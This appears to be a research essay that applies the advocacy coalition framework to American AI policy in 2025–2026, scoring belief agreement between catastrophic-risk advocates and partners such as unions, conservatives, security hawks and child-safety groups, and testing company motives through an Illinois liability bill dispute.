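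Lake's figures for the share of sentences coded are also inconsistent. In the main text, he reports that the rules classified about nine per cent of sentences on average. In the appendix, he reports that the median share of uncoded sentences was 51 per cent, and that three-quarters of the papers had at least 38 per cent of their sentences coded. These figures can't all be right if they use the same definition of a coded sentence. He checked random samples by hand but reports no rate of agreement.

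Lake also acknowledges that his groups are not alliances, that he did not observe how officials drafted the law, and that keyword rules miss positions that lawyers and business associations express in technical legal language. His groups could be tested against participants' answers to the consultation's structured questionnaire, which he chose not to use for measuring beliefs. If members of one group gave opposite answers to the same question, their similar vocabulary would be weak evidence of shared beliefs. Lake also cites a peer-reviewed article by Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith on what companies and other non-state actors wanted from EU regulation of AI. Comparing his groups with the article's results by type of actor would be a second test.

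### What two American coalitions can hide

Researchers who presented in Bologna in August 2025 applied the advocacy coalition framework to American AI policy under President Biden. They coded beliefs using some categories they had chosen beforehand and others they drew from the material, and they identified two coalitions. The "innovation regulationists" have a libertarian outlook and want minimal regulation, while the "ethical regulationists" want stricter controls. The researchers conclude that the first coalition succeeded in keeping regulation limited.

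Dividing actors into two coalitions is reasonable for the broad question of whether AI needs strict rules, but it puts everyone who wants stricter controls on the same side. A group that supports one reporting rule looks like a full member of the coalition, so the division cannot identify partners that share only the coalition's secondary beliefs.

A two-sided map also hides differences that emerged after the Biden years. The Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet, reported that when the White House published a framework for national AI legislation on 20 March 2026, child-safety campaigners tried to steer it towards the strongest possible protections for children, while accelerationists wanted minimal restrictions. A two-sided map would group the child-safety campaigners with civil rights groups and catastrophic-risk advocates, with whom they may share little beyond the wish for tighter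 rules.

The number of coalitions a study finds can also depend on what the researcher codes. Leifeld points out that coding the reasons for and against a single proposal will produce two camps by design, whereas coding positions on many proposals can reveal more. A study that finds two camps can still measure the differences within each, as Aerang Nam has done for disputes over offshore wind in an article featured in Policy & Politics' *Advancing policy scholarship*. In AI policy, the supporters of stricter controls would be the most useful group to start with.

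The claim that the innovation regulationists succeeded needs separate evidence. They got the limited regulation they wanted, but Congress often fails to pass bills for reasons unrelated to lobbying, such as party conflict or a crowded agenda.

### Scoring each layer separately

A simple score can show whether two groups agree mainly on secondary matters:

score = (agreements − disagreements) / items

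The score runs from 1 for complete agreement to −1 for complete opposition. If a catastrophic-risk group and a civil rights group agree on all five secondary items in the analyst's list (audits, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, compute thresholds and penalties), their secondary score is 5/5 = 1.0.

The list also has five policy-core items. Both groups want binding government standards and restrictions on the open release of the most capable models. They disagree about halting development, which harms to prioritize, and liability. The civil rights group wants developers to compensate everyone they injure, while the other group would exempt developers who pass a safety audit. Their policy-core score is (2 − 3)/5 = −0.2, which makes them secondary-only partners, or nearly so.

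But liability is a borderline case between policy-core and secondary beliefs. If the analyst moves it to the secondary list, the secondary score falls to (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67 and the policy-core score rises to (2 − 2)/4 = 0.

| Where liability goes | Secondary score | Policy-core score | Score on all ten items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy core | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Secondary | 0.67 | 0 | 0.4 |

The gap between the layers has shrunk from 1.2 to 0.67, although the groups' beliefs have not changed. Any study that relies on such a gap should publish the scores under both placements. The last column shows why separate scores are necessary. Its overall value of 0.4 suggests a fairly comfortable partnership. If the study also included an accelerationist group that opposed both partners on most items, a procedure that had to form two groups would put the partners together.

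The score also gives every item equal weight, although a dispute over halting AI development could easily outweigh all five secondary agreements. Assigning different weights would also be arbitrary, unless they were based on evidence of what each group had given up in the past. Listing the disputed items next to the score is more informative. With only five items, a single reversal also changes the score a great deal. If the two groups settled their dispute about liability, the policy-core score would rise from −0.2 to 0.2.

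### Silence and strategic statements

Suppose an analyst studied the same two groups a year earlier, when they had publicly agreed on two policy-core items and neither had said anything about the other three (halting development, liability and which harms come first). If the analyst treats silence as neutral, the score is 2/5 = 0.4. Counting only the items that both groups have addressed gives 2/2 = 1.0. The true value, which cannot be observed yet, is −0.2.

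Both conventions make the groups look more compatible than they are. This error is likely to be common, since partners have good reason to keep quiet about their disagreements. It is more accurate to report a range, which here runs from −0.2 if the groups disagree on all three open items to 1.0 if they agree on all three. This range is too wide to tell from the public texts whether the groups are compatible, so somebody has to ask them directly.

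Groups may also state positions they don't hold, or hold only weakly. A company can endorse regulation in general while opposing every actual bill. Coders can compare what a group tells a government with what it tells its own members and donors, and give more weight to statements that hurt its own interests, such as those that annoyed a funder or an ally. If a group consistently says different things to different audiences, the coder should record both positions instead of averaging them.

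### Language models as coders

Lake decided against using language models because they needed more computing power than he had and he could not trace how they produced their results. A capable model would probably not count the name of a competition authority as a belief in markets. It could also code whether IDEMIA favours facial recognition, which his rules could not.

The published evidence is less reassuring about using models to infer unstated beliefs. In the podcast study by Truong and colleagues, the models supplied most of the moral premises themselves. This may be useful for reconstructing an argument, but in a study of coalitions it would attribute beliefs to actors who had not expressed them. Having several models check one another does not solve the problem, because models that learned from similar texts may make the same mistakes. Agreement between a model and a trained person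 is stronger evidence.

Earlier work suggests a more modest role. Leifeld describes an experiment by Haunss and colleagues, published in 2020, that combined human coding with machine learning. It may not have saved much time, but it could reproduce the core of a discourse network with high reliability. Current models are much more capable, so they may also save time. But the network's core consists of the actors with the most and clearest statements, whereas partners that share only secondary beliefs are often at the edge, where a few errors matter more.

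Even a small error rate distorts similarity scores. If two groups agree on everything and a coder, human or machine, gets 90 per cent of positions right and makes its mistakes at random, it will record an agreement only when it is right about both groups or wrong about both, which happens 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The expected score, the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, although the true score is 1.0. Random errors pull every score towards zero, so allies look less similar and opponents less opposed. Systematic errors can do the opposite, as when a model codes every ambiguous passage as support and makes two vague organisations look like allies.

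Anyone who uses a language model should therefore code a random sample of texts from each camp by hand and compare the model's errors across camps. The model could be 90 per cent accurate overall, but 97 per cent accurate for companies with clear policy papers and 70 per cent accurate for small campaign groups. The sample should omit names, as it would for human coders, and include passages that state no position, to test whether the model will answer "not stated". For now, it is sensible to have the model search thousands of texts for relevant passages and have people judge the policy-core positions, which are fewer and matter most.

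### Whether a cluster is an alliance

K-means clustering always returns the number of groups the analyst requests, as the Swiss surveys in nascent fields showed. Lake tried every number from three to ten before choosing six, partly because the six groups were easy to interpret. One of his checks, the silhouette score, compares each organisation's closeness to its own group with its closeness to the nearest other group. The score was highest for fewer than six groups and declined gradually, which he takes to mean that the papers had no single natural division. A study should report how often each pair of organisations ends up in the same group as the number of groups changes, because a pairing that holds from three groups to ten is a safer finding than one that appears only at six.

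Even a stable group is evidence only that its members hold similar views. To call it an advocacy coalition, the analyst also needs evidence that they coordinate, such as shared drafts of a bill, joint meetings with legislators or a common campaign budget. In a study of German water policy, Schaub and Metz compared a network of public statements with a network of working relationships. Leifeld reports that the two networks revealed similar coalitions with somewhat different members. Public statements may therefore be good enough for a rough map of a field, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a particular organization belongs to a coalition.

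Contact does not prove coordination either. Karimo and colleagues describe a study by Lee and Dodge of an American fracking dispute, in which most organisations stayed in touch with some they distrusted. They did so to monitor, persuade or discourage their opponents. A survey on AI policy should therefore ask whom an organisation has drafted or planned something with, not just whom it has exchanged information with.

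In *The Advocacy Coalition Index*, Satoh, Gronow and Ylä-Anttila (2023) propose a standard measure that combines belief similarity and coordination. They tested it on climate policy in Finland and Sweden, where it identified the actors that contributed most to each coalition and those that connected rival ones. The index would make studies of AI policy easier to compare. But researchers looking for partners who agree only on secondary beliefs should also report the two components separately, because a single value could hide a pair that works together closely despite disagreeing on fundamentals. They also should not assume that the same degree of similarity leads to the same amount of cooperation everywhere, since *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies* (2025) argues that political institutions affect how strongly shared beliefs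 influence coordination.

The hypothetical catastrophic-risk and civil rights groups, with scores of 1.0 and −0.2, would be a good test of the framework if they had spent a year drafting a bill together, but not if they had only signed the same letter, because then they would have no alliance that could break up.

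## Sorting the partners of catastrophic-risk advocates by what they share

In 2025 and 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works to prevent large-scale harm from advanced technology, won support for its AI demands from evangelical leaders, trade unions, actors, a retired admiral and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. Each endorsed a one-sentence call to prohibit superintelligence, a longer declaration of principles, or both. The reasons they gave and the demands they make in their own writing are better evidence of how far they agree with catastrophic-risk advocates than their signatures are.

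### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. Its short introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security and human extinction. The Statement has more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from the campaign group Ekō, which ran the same petition.

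The signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the conservative broadcasters Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also lists the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, former Irish president Mary Robinson and several actors.

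The prohibition meets two of the three tests for a policy-core item. It would apply to every developer, and it would take the decision to build superintelligence away from companies. Nobody knows how many signatories would reject an otherwise good bill that lacked it, because signing required almost nothing of them. The Statement also doesn't specify which government would enforce the ban, who would judge whether scientists agree, or how the public would consent, so people with opposite views on international authority could all accept it.

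If both conditions were met, with scientists agreeing that superintelligence was safe and most voters wanting it, Russell would presumably drop his objection, since he describes the Statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, calls superintelligent machines dangerous, "immoral" and "completely unnecessary", and proof of safety would address only the danger. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objects to AI that imitates people, grooms children and sells advertising, none of which requires superintelligence.

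The reasons overlap more than this variety suggests. Moore, the actor Stephen Fry, Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals and the former White House security official Jon Wolfsthal all warned that people might be unable to control such systems, which is how catastrophic-risk advocates define the problem. The institute chose which comments to publish, so we can't tell from them how common this view is among the signatories, but they are good evidence that some partners outside AI research share it.

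The Statement's signatories therefore share a policy-core preference, though for partly different reasons. They agree on more than a reporting rule, but a bill could still divide them. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until safety rules exist. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations and that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. A signatory who hopes for safe superintelligence one day could support the pause but oppose the permanent ban.

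### Disputes missing from the Pro-Human AI Declaration

The institute's second document required more cooperation than a statement that people can sign without meeting. In early January 2026, about 90 people met at a hotel in New Orleans, and none of them knew who else was coming until they arrived, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). They included church leaders, union representatives, progressive organisers and Trump supporters. Hardin (2026) reports in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* that the group wrote the text in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. This joint drafting is a form of coordination, though the release does not list who wrote which principles.

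*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles and has the support of 313 organisations. It repeats the conditional prohibition on superintelligence and adds off-switches, testing of chatbots before release, legal liability for developers, and criminal penalties for some executives. It also rejects legal personhood for AI.

None of the principles mentions racial discrimination, copyright, collective bargaining or China. Each subject is central to at least one group of partners, and most would cause disagreement among pastors, union officials and Trump supporters. The drafters may have avoided them for that reason or because they wanted a short text. Either way, an analyst has to look elsewhere to find what each group would add.

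AI ethics advocates have openly disagreed with the institute more than its other potential partners have. In March 2023 the institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe how researchers on the social effects of AI criticised the letter for giving too much attention to speculative risks and too little to harm the industry was already causing. Bristow et al. treat AI ethics and AI safety as overlapping communities, and the signatures on the Declaration fit that view. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a prominent critic of the power of large technology companies, endorsed it, as did the consumer group Public Citizen. Both could endorse it for its principles on concentrated power without agreeing that extinction is the main danger. A few such endorsements are weak evidence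 about civil-rights organisations, since the Declaration barely covers their work on biased hiring or policing.

### Unions and creators

The Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, issued a supplement to the Declaration. In it, the institute supports the Declaration's "spirit" and five general themes but does not expressly support its individual principles. The institute calls work essential to human dignity and asks for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, and a say for workers in AI research, but it does not mention superintelligence.

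The Tech Institute also disagrees with many catastrophic-risk advocates about what AI can do. It stresses AI's limitations and argues that AI does not replace the knowledge and hands-on experience that many jobs require, while these advocates expect systems that could do nearly all such work. Both beliefs support rules on AI today, but evidence that AI can do a job well would strengthen the advocates' case for a halt and undermine part of the union's argument.

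Catastrophic-risk advocates and unions are most likely to split over whether companies may replace most workers with AI that people can control. Someone whose main concern is extinction could accept this if governments shared out the wealth. A union would lose its members, and it could refuse even generous payments because it believes work gives people dignity.

Creators also object to AI companies' use of their work and likenesses. The AFL-CIO supplement includes a demand for copyright protection, and SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, supports the Declaration. The actor Ashley Judd, who campaigns against non-consensual deepfakes, spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a rally the Future of Life Institute held in Washington in September 2026, according to Il Foglio's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon join forces against the “tech oligarchs”* (2026). If developers paid every artist and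 asked for consent before copying a voice, many creators would have what they wanted, but the risk of losing control would be the same. Fry would still object to superintelligence for his own reason, so a union's position on copyright does not represent every artist who signed.

### Family conservatives

The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, appears in three alliances with different members. It endorsed the Declaration alongside unions and progressive Democrats. Late in 2025 it published a letter asking Trump not to sign an executive order against state AI laws. The institute's *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* lists among the signatories Common Sense Media and Fairplay, which campaign on children's use of media, and Encode AI, a youth-led group that works on AI safety. In March 2026 the institute joined the Heritage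 Foundation and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation on the policy council of a new conservative group, the Alliance for a Better Future.

Michael Toscano, who directs the think tank's technology programme, has given the clearest account of its reasons. When the Declaration appeared, he accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". He wants AI to serve the family, the worker and the common good. His position overlaps with the catastrophic-risk advocates' wish to keep humans in charge, but he condemns the purpose he sees behind AI development as well as its dangers. He could still object to AI companions that worked exactly as intended, because they would take the place of family and friends.

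Toscano's charge resembles the one Gebru and Torres make from the left. He aims it at companies and the government, but some catastrophic-risk advocates come from movements that hope to enhance humans through technology. An alliance with family conservatives is therefore most likely to fail over whether it would be right to build superintelligence that everybody agreed was safe. Legislatures may never take up that question, and until one does, both sides can support the prohibition.

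The Alliance for a Better Future presents a more immediate difficulty. In *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards*, its chairman, Tim Estes, argues that America needs trustworthy AI that respects human dignity to win the AI race. The Institute for Family Studies can belong to this group and endorse the prohibition as long as winning the race means building useful products. A bill to stop the training of more capable models would force it to choose between the group's goal of winning the race and the prohibition.

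### The populist right and pro-industry Republicans

Family conservatives and Bannon's populists both oppose the White House's AI policy, but the populists focus more on national sovereignty and the power of elites. In May 2026, more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, sent Trump a letter asking him to have the government test and approve the most powerful models before release. More than 30 pastors signed it, according to The Washington Stand's *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) contrasts the request with the prevailing view in the White House that America will win the AI race by keeping regulation light.

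On the pro-industry side, Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group, and others asked Congress in January 2026 for a temporary federal framework that would override state AI laws. Their reasons, given in Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), were innovation, competition and national security. But in March, more than 50 Republican state lawmakers from 22 states wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about his efforts against state regulation, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *The White House’s AI Strongarming Frustrates Fellow Republicans* (2026).

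Leicht explains in *AI & Jobs* why Republican leaders find it hard to side with the populists. The party depends on an alliance between Trump's populist supporters and wealthy technologists, and turning against AI would alienate many of the technologists. Conservatives who want AI regulation have a similar problem, since they could lose influence over a Republican president by supporting Sanders's bill.

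The quarrel gives catastrophic-risk advocates valuable partners, because a Republican president may listen to Bannon when he would ignore a computer scientist. But it doesn't make the populists agree with the advocates about who should decide. At the September assembly, Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to quarantine the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Sanders wanted legislation and binding international rules, but Bannon told the same audience that the remedy had to be executive action.

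Even when they appeared at the same event, the two men did not coordinate. Sanders's spokesperson said that they were not working together and didn't wish to share a stage, Il Foglio reported, and they spoke one after the other. Both had ties to the Future of Life Institute but not to each other. If their quarrel over China came to a vote in Congress, the institute could lose one of them, even though the two had never been allies.

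### Distrust of companies and fear of losing control

Bannon and Sanders both attack technology "oligarchs", and this shared language makes the partners sound more united than they are. Two questions can separate the beliefs behind it. Would the group object to a fully controllable system owned by a large technology company? Would it object to an uncontrollable system built by an organisation it trusted? A group that distrusts companies would answer yes to the first, a group that fears losing control would answer yes to the second, and some groups will answer yes to both.

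Sanders seems to be one who would. He attacks AI billionaires, but he also compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons, which are dangerous whoever owns them. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) describes left-leaning "AI populists" who believe the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself. They would presumably answer yes only to the first. If Congress broke up the largest AI companies or put frontier development under public ownership, they might consider the problem solved, while catastrophic-risk advocates would still want a halt.

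Distrust of companies can also turn against catastrophic-risk advocates. At the assembly, Bannon claimed that AI companies were exploiting public alarm to build "a moat, a cartel". *Dossier*, a pro-Trump commentary, makes almost the same accusation but extends it to the safety movement. Its piece *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* argues that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and his allies want rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford, an international regulator and a deal with China. Anyone who already believes that safety rules are a trick by large companies could easily come to distrust the advocates who ask for them. An endorsement from an AI company could therefore drive away the partners who joined catastrophic-risk advocates out of hostility to those companies.

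Populist hostility to elites creates a similar risk. The May letter objects to "unelected elites" who experiment on the public, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. The phrase refers to AI companies, but it could equally describe a panel of AI scientists, and the Statement's first condition gives scientists a large part in deciding whether to lift the ban.

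### Security hawks

National-security hawks and catastrophic-risk advocates both want to keep advanced chips out of China. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, for example, wants to restrict foreign adversaries' access to them. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, supports stronger export controls partly because they would improve America's bargaining position if it ever sought an AI treaty with China. Hawks want the controls to preserve the American lead, which a treaty that paused development could give away.

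Both sides also want AI companies to protect their model weights from Chinese theft. Congress may soon give them some of what they want. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push to include stricter chip controls in the year-end defence bill, after allegations that a major Nvidia customer had helped supply restricted chips to China. If the push succeeded, the two sides would have one less reason to work together and would face their dispute over a treaty sooner.

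Some people with security backgrounds are not hawks in this sense. Wolfsthal calls artificial general intelligence a common challenge for all humanity, and Mullen and Rice signed the Statement. Former officials who see AI as an arms-control problem may share the catastrophic-risk advocates' policy core, including their view of international authority. A coder should ask whether a security group would accept a pause if inspectors could verify that China had paused too.

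### Are child-safety groups allies or secondary-only partners?

Child-safety groups are the hardest to place, because the evidence supports two opposite answers.

On one reading, child-safety groups are secondary-only partners. They want to stop chatbots from manipulating children or encouraging suicide, and rules on age, design and testing could achieve that without slowing frontier development. *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech* (Macias, 2026) reports that Janet Kelly, who runs the Alliance for a Better Future, frames the choice as whether AI will propel children into the future or harm them. That is a question about how people use a product. A child-safety group might gladly accept a law that made chatbots safe for teenagers and left companies free to build superintelligence.

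On the other reading, parents' groups and catastrophic-risk advocates are policy-core allies because they agree on who should set safety rules. The parents' groups that signed the letter to Trump accused "Big Tech" of trying to strip away the few protections families have. In April 2026, the Tech Oversight Project and 13 other organisations, including child-safety and AI safety groups, urged Democrats in Congress to reject endorsements from Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and executives. The Tech Oversight Project's *COALITION LETTER* (2026) objects that the fund wants to block state laws that protect children. Who writes the rules is a policy-core question, and many catastrophic-risk advocates also want public authorities rather than companies to write them.

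A test case would be a bill that combined strong protections for children with self-regulation for frontier models. A child-safety group that accepted it would be a secondary-only partner. A group that refused because it believed companies shouldn't write their own safety rules on any subject would be putting a policy-core belief above its most important practical aim. The test also applies to catastrophic-risk groups. One of them might accept weaker rules on chatbots in return for strict testing of frontier models, which would give its partners good reason to doubt the alliance.

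On present evidence, the second reading fits these groups better on authority, because they have publicly opposed company influence more than once. The first fits better on the nature of the problem, since nothing in their campaigns depends on AI escaping human control. It is best to class them as policy-core allies on authority alone. This agreement should hold the alliance together against self-regulation, but it gives no reason to expect their help with a halt.

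### The partners compared

The table describes the usual position of American organisations in each group in December 2026. Confidence is medium where a group's own texts and some of its actions support the entry, and low where the evidence comes mainly from individuals or from a few signatures. No entry has high confidence, because that would require a group to have rejected a bill over the disputed question despite liking the rest of it.

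| Partner | Deep-core overlap | Policy-core agreement and conflict | Shared secondary aims | Question most likely to divide | Classification and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics and civil-rights groups | Some share a distrust of concentrated power | Agree on binding rules; disagree on which harms come first | Audits, incident reporting | Should an agency test first for bias or for knowledge of weapons? | Secondary-only for many; low |
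| Child-safety groups | A duty to protect vulnerable people | Agree that companies should not set the rules; differ on the main problem | Testing before release, penalties | Would strong chatbot rules justify self-regulation of frontier models? | Policy-core allies on authority only; medium |
| Labour unions | Technology should serve people | Agree on binding rules; differ on whether lost work or lost control matters most | Transparency, workplace safeguards | May companies replace most workers with AI that people can control? | Secondary-only; medium |
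| Family and religious conservatives | Humans should rank above machines | Agree on prohibiting superintelligence for now; differ on why | Testing, labels on AI content | Would safe superintelligence still be wrong? | Policy-core allies on the prohibition; low |
| Populist right | Little, beyond suspicion of unaccountable power | Agree on government approval of models; disagree on international authority | Testing, chip controls | Should America sign an AI treaty with China? | Policy-core allies at home only; medium |
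| Security hawks | The state should prepare for grave threats | Agree that advanced AI is a security problem; disagree on giving up a lead | Chip controls, protection of model weights | Would a verified pause be worth losing the lead? | Secondary-only; medium |
| Creators | Human work has value beyond its price | Agree on limiting company power; differ on the main problem | Labels, rules on imitation | Would consent and payment settle the matter? | Secondary-only for many; low |

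Security hawks and unions are the clearest examples of partners who share only secondary beliefs with catastrophic-risk advocates. The framework predicts that ties to the hawks will fail if a treaty with China becomes a real option, and that ties to the unions will fail if governments have to decide whether safe AI may replace most workers.

### Leaders, members and funders

Each row of the table groups together people who may disagree. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute supported the spirit of the Declaration, while the American Federation of Teachers, an AFL-CIO member union, is listed as a supporter. The teachers' union also gave money to Guardrails Alliance, a political fund that Gage places among the AI populists. The union has therefore backed both a ban on superintelligence and a campaign whose organisers, according to Gage, see ownership as the real problem, but neither act shows what its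 teachers believe.

Surveys of the public are a poor substitute for surveys of members. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute polled 1,004 likely voters, and 69 per cent wanted to prohibit superintelligence until it was proven safe. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, so the result depends on how the institute worded them (*New Poll*, 2026). People may also vote against data centres without having an opinion on superintelligence. By Gage's count, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry in November 2026. Landes cites a count in which about 33 of roughly 45 passed with restrictions, and attributes the votes mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

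Money can also make an alliance look closer than it is. In February 2026, Public First Action, a political group backed by Anthropic, launched an advertisement in Tennessee supporting Senator Marsha Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Gage says the group's network regards advanced AI as potentially catastrophic. Its donors may have supported Blackburn because they wanted an ally on frontier models, while parents who liked the advertisement cared about social media. If she later voted against rules on frontier models, the donors would no longer have that reason to help her, but the parents' reason for supporting her would remain.

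A coder who reads platforms may classify the Alliance for a Better Future differently from one who follows spending. The group presents itself as a campaign for AI safeguards, but Gage calls it a "pro-AI group" and an ally of Leading the Future, and reports that it spent about $2 million on three Republican candidates for the Senate. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the group wants America to win the AI race and children to be protected. For each organisation, a coder should record who signed and in what capacity, what its members say in surveys, and who pays, and should leave the members' column blank if nobody has surveyed them.

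## Telling shared beliefs from commercial interests

AI companies endorse some of the same measures as catastrophic-risk advocates, but their statements rarely reveal why. A developer that supports mandatory audits may believe its models could cause a disaster, or it may expect audits to burden its rivals more than itself, or both.

A company's reasons for supporting a rule affect what would end its alliance with advocates. If it shares their policy-core beliefs, it should stay even when the rule becomes expensive, although it may still quarrel with them over halting development. A company that backs the rule for profit should leave once the rule stops being profitable, even if nobody has raised a policy-core question.

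### Purposive and material groups

The framework distinguishes purposive groups, formed around a cause (such as environmental charities), from material groups, formed around economic gain (such as trade associations). Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected leaders of purposive groups to have less freedom than leaders of material groups to depart from their group's stated beliefs. People join a charity because they agree with it and may quit if its leaders change course, while members of a trade association will accept most positions that protect their income. If they are right, an AI company can drop a safety position faster than a campaign group can.

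The evidence for this hypothesis is thin. Pechmann and Hinkel tested it on German policy towards about 1.6 million tonnes of munitions dumped at sea after the Second World War, using interviews and documents covering 2000 to 2021. Both types of actor could be inflexible about their own kind of motive and more flexible about the other. By analogy, an AI company would be firm about its revenue and flexible about safety, while a safety charity would be firm about preventing catastrophe and flexible about American competitiveness. Which group is more constrained would then depend on the kind of motive at stake.

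Aerang Nam, writing for Policy & Politics, treats constraint as a matter of degree and measures how many beliefs an organisation expresses and how intensely. Researchers could use that measure to compare AI companies with charities. Keith Dowding considers most of the framework's hypotheses relatively trivial and few of them confirmed.

An analyst should not assume that companies act only from self-interest. Sabatier and Weible allow for altruism and want researchers to find out what actors value. Some AI companies are hard to classify as driven by either beliefs or commercial interests, because they began with a mission and later took investors' money.

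Interest-based support can be useful too. In the German case, financial and political interests at first helped keep the munitions where they were. Later these interests aligned with environmental goals, and actors motivated by either campaigned together for systematic clearance.

### Four tests of motive

An analyst can look for situations in which belief and profit would lead a company to act differently, most obviously when a rule would cost it money. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) wrote to California's governor in support of a bill on children's use of companion chatbots. It said the bill built on measures it had already advanced through its products, so compliance may have cost it little. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that eight months earlier the company's representative had opposed a duty to tell copyright holders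 whether their works were in a model's training data. The New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement at the time. This pattern fits self-interest, but OpenAI could also sincerely think that the first rule was wise and the second was not.

Even a company's support for a rule that would cost it money may not reflect shared beliefs. The rule might cost its rivals more or head off a harsher one, or the company might expect the bill to fail.

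Another test, though an inconclusive one, is whether a company supports the same rule in different states. A company that believes in a rule should want it in Illinois as well as California, but a company may also support it in both states because it benefits commercially in both. A company that supports a bill in one state and opposes a bill with the same title in the other may still be acting on a consistent belief, because the bills may differ in the clause it cares about.

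Companies may also say one thing in public and another in private. *SB 53 might actually pass*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that industry opponents loudly attacked SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, in 2024. A year later, they made most of their complaints about its successor, SB 53, in the office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. However, outsiders usually learn about such meetings from people with a stake in the bill, and a lobbyist who privately asks for clearer wording isn't necessarily contradicting a public position.

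Finally, an analyst can check whether a company keeps its policy position when its market position changes. For example, Anthropic overtook OpenAI's valuation in May 2026, when it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $900 billion. Self-interest might lead a new market leader to want strict rules that keep challengers out, or light ones that let it keep growing. An analyst who doesn't choose between these predictions beforehand can explain any later position as self-interest. New evidence about the technology may also arrive at the same time, making it hard to tell which change affected the company's position.

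### The Illinois liability shield

These tests can be tried on a 2026 dispute in Illinois, because OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides. In February, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for "critical harms". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), the text of the bill, defines these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

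To qualify for protection, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and follow it, publish a transparency report, and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Carelessness alone would not have disqualified it. The developer didn't need to publish either document if it reasonably expected no material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

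Wired first reported OpenAI's support for the bill, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). OpenAI told Wired that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm and still let people and businesses use the technology. A few days later, Wired was also first to report Anthropic's opposition, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, told Munis that the bill offered "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

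Two law professors criticised the shield in her article. Anat Lior said that the law on highly dangerous activities usually ignores a company's state of mind, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness set the bar very low. Gabriel Weil said developers would get near-total protection for meeting a very weak requirement.

Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety and child-protection plans, created a system for reporting incidents, and made developers liable for some harms to children.

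OpenAI changed its position in May. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, OpenAI representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did not support the liability shield. She said it had testified for SB 3444 to help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the shield for an endorsement. OpenAI also joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, a later version of SB 3261 that required independent audits.

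SB 3444 never left committee, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026).

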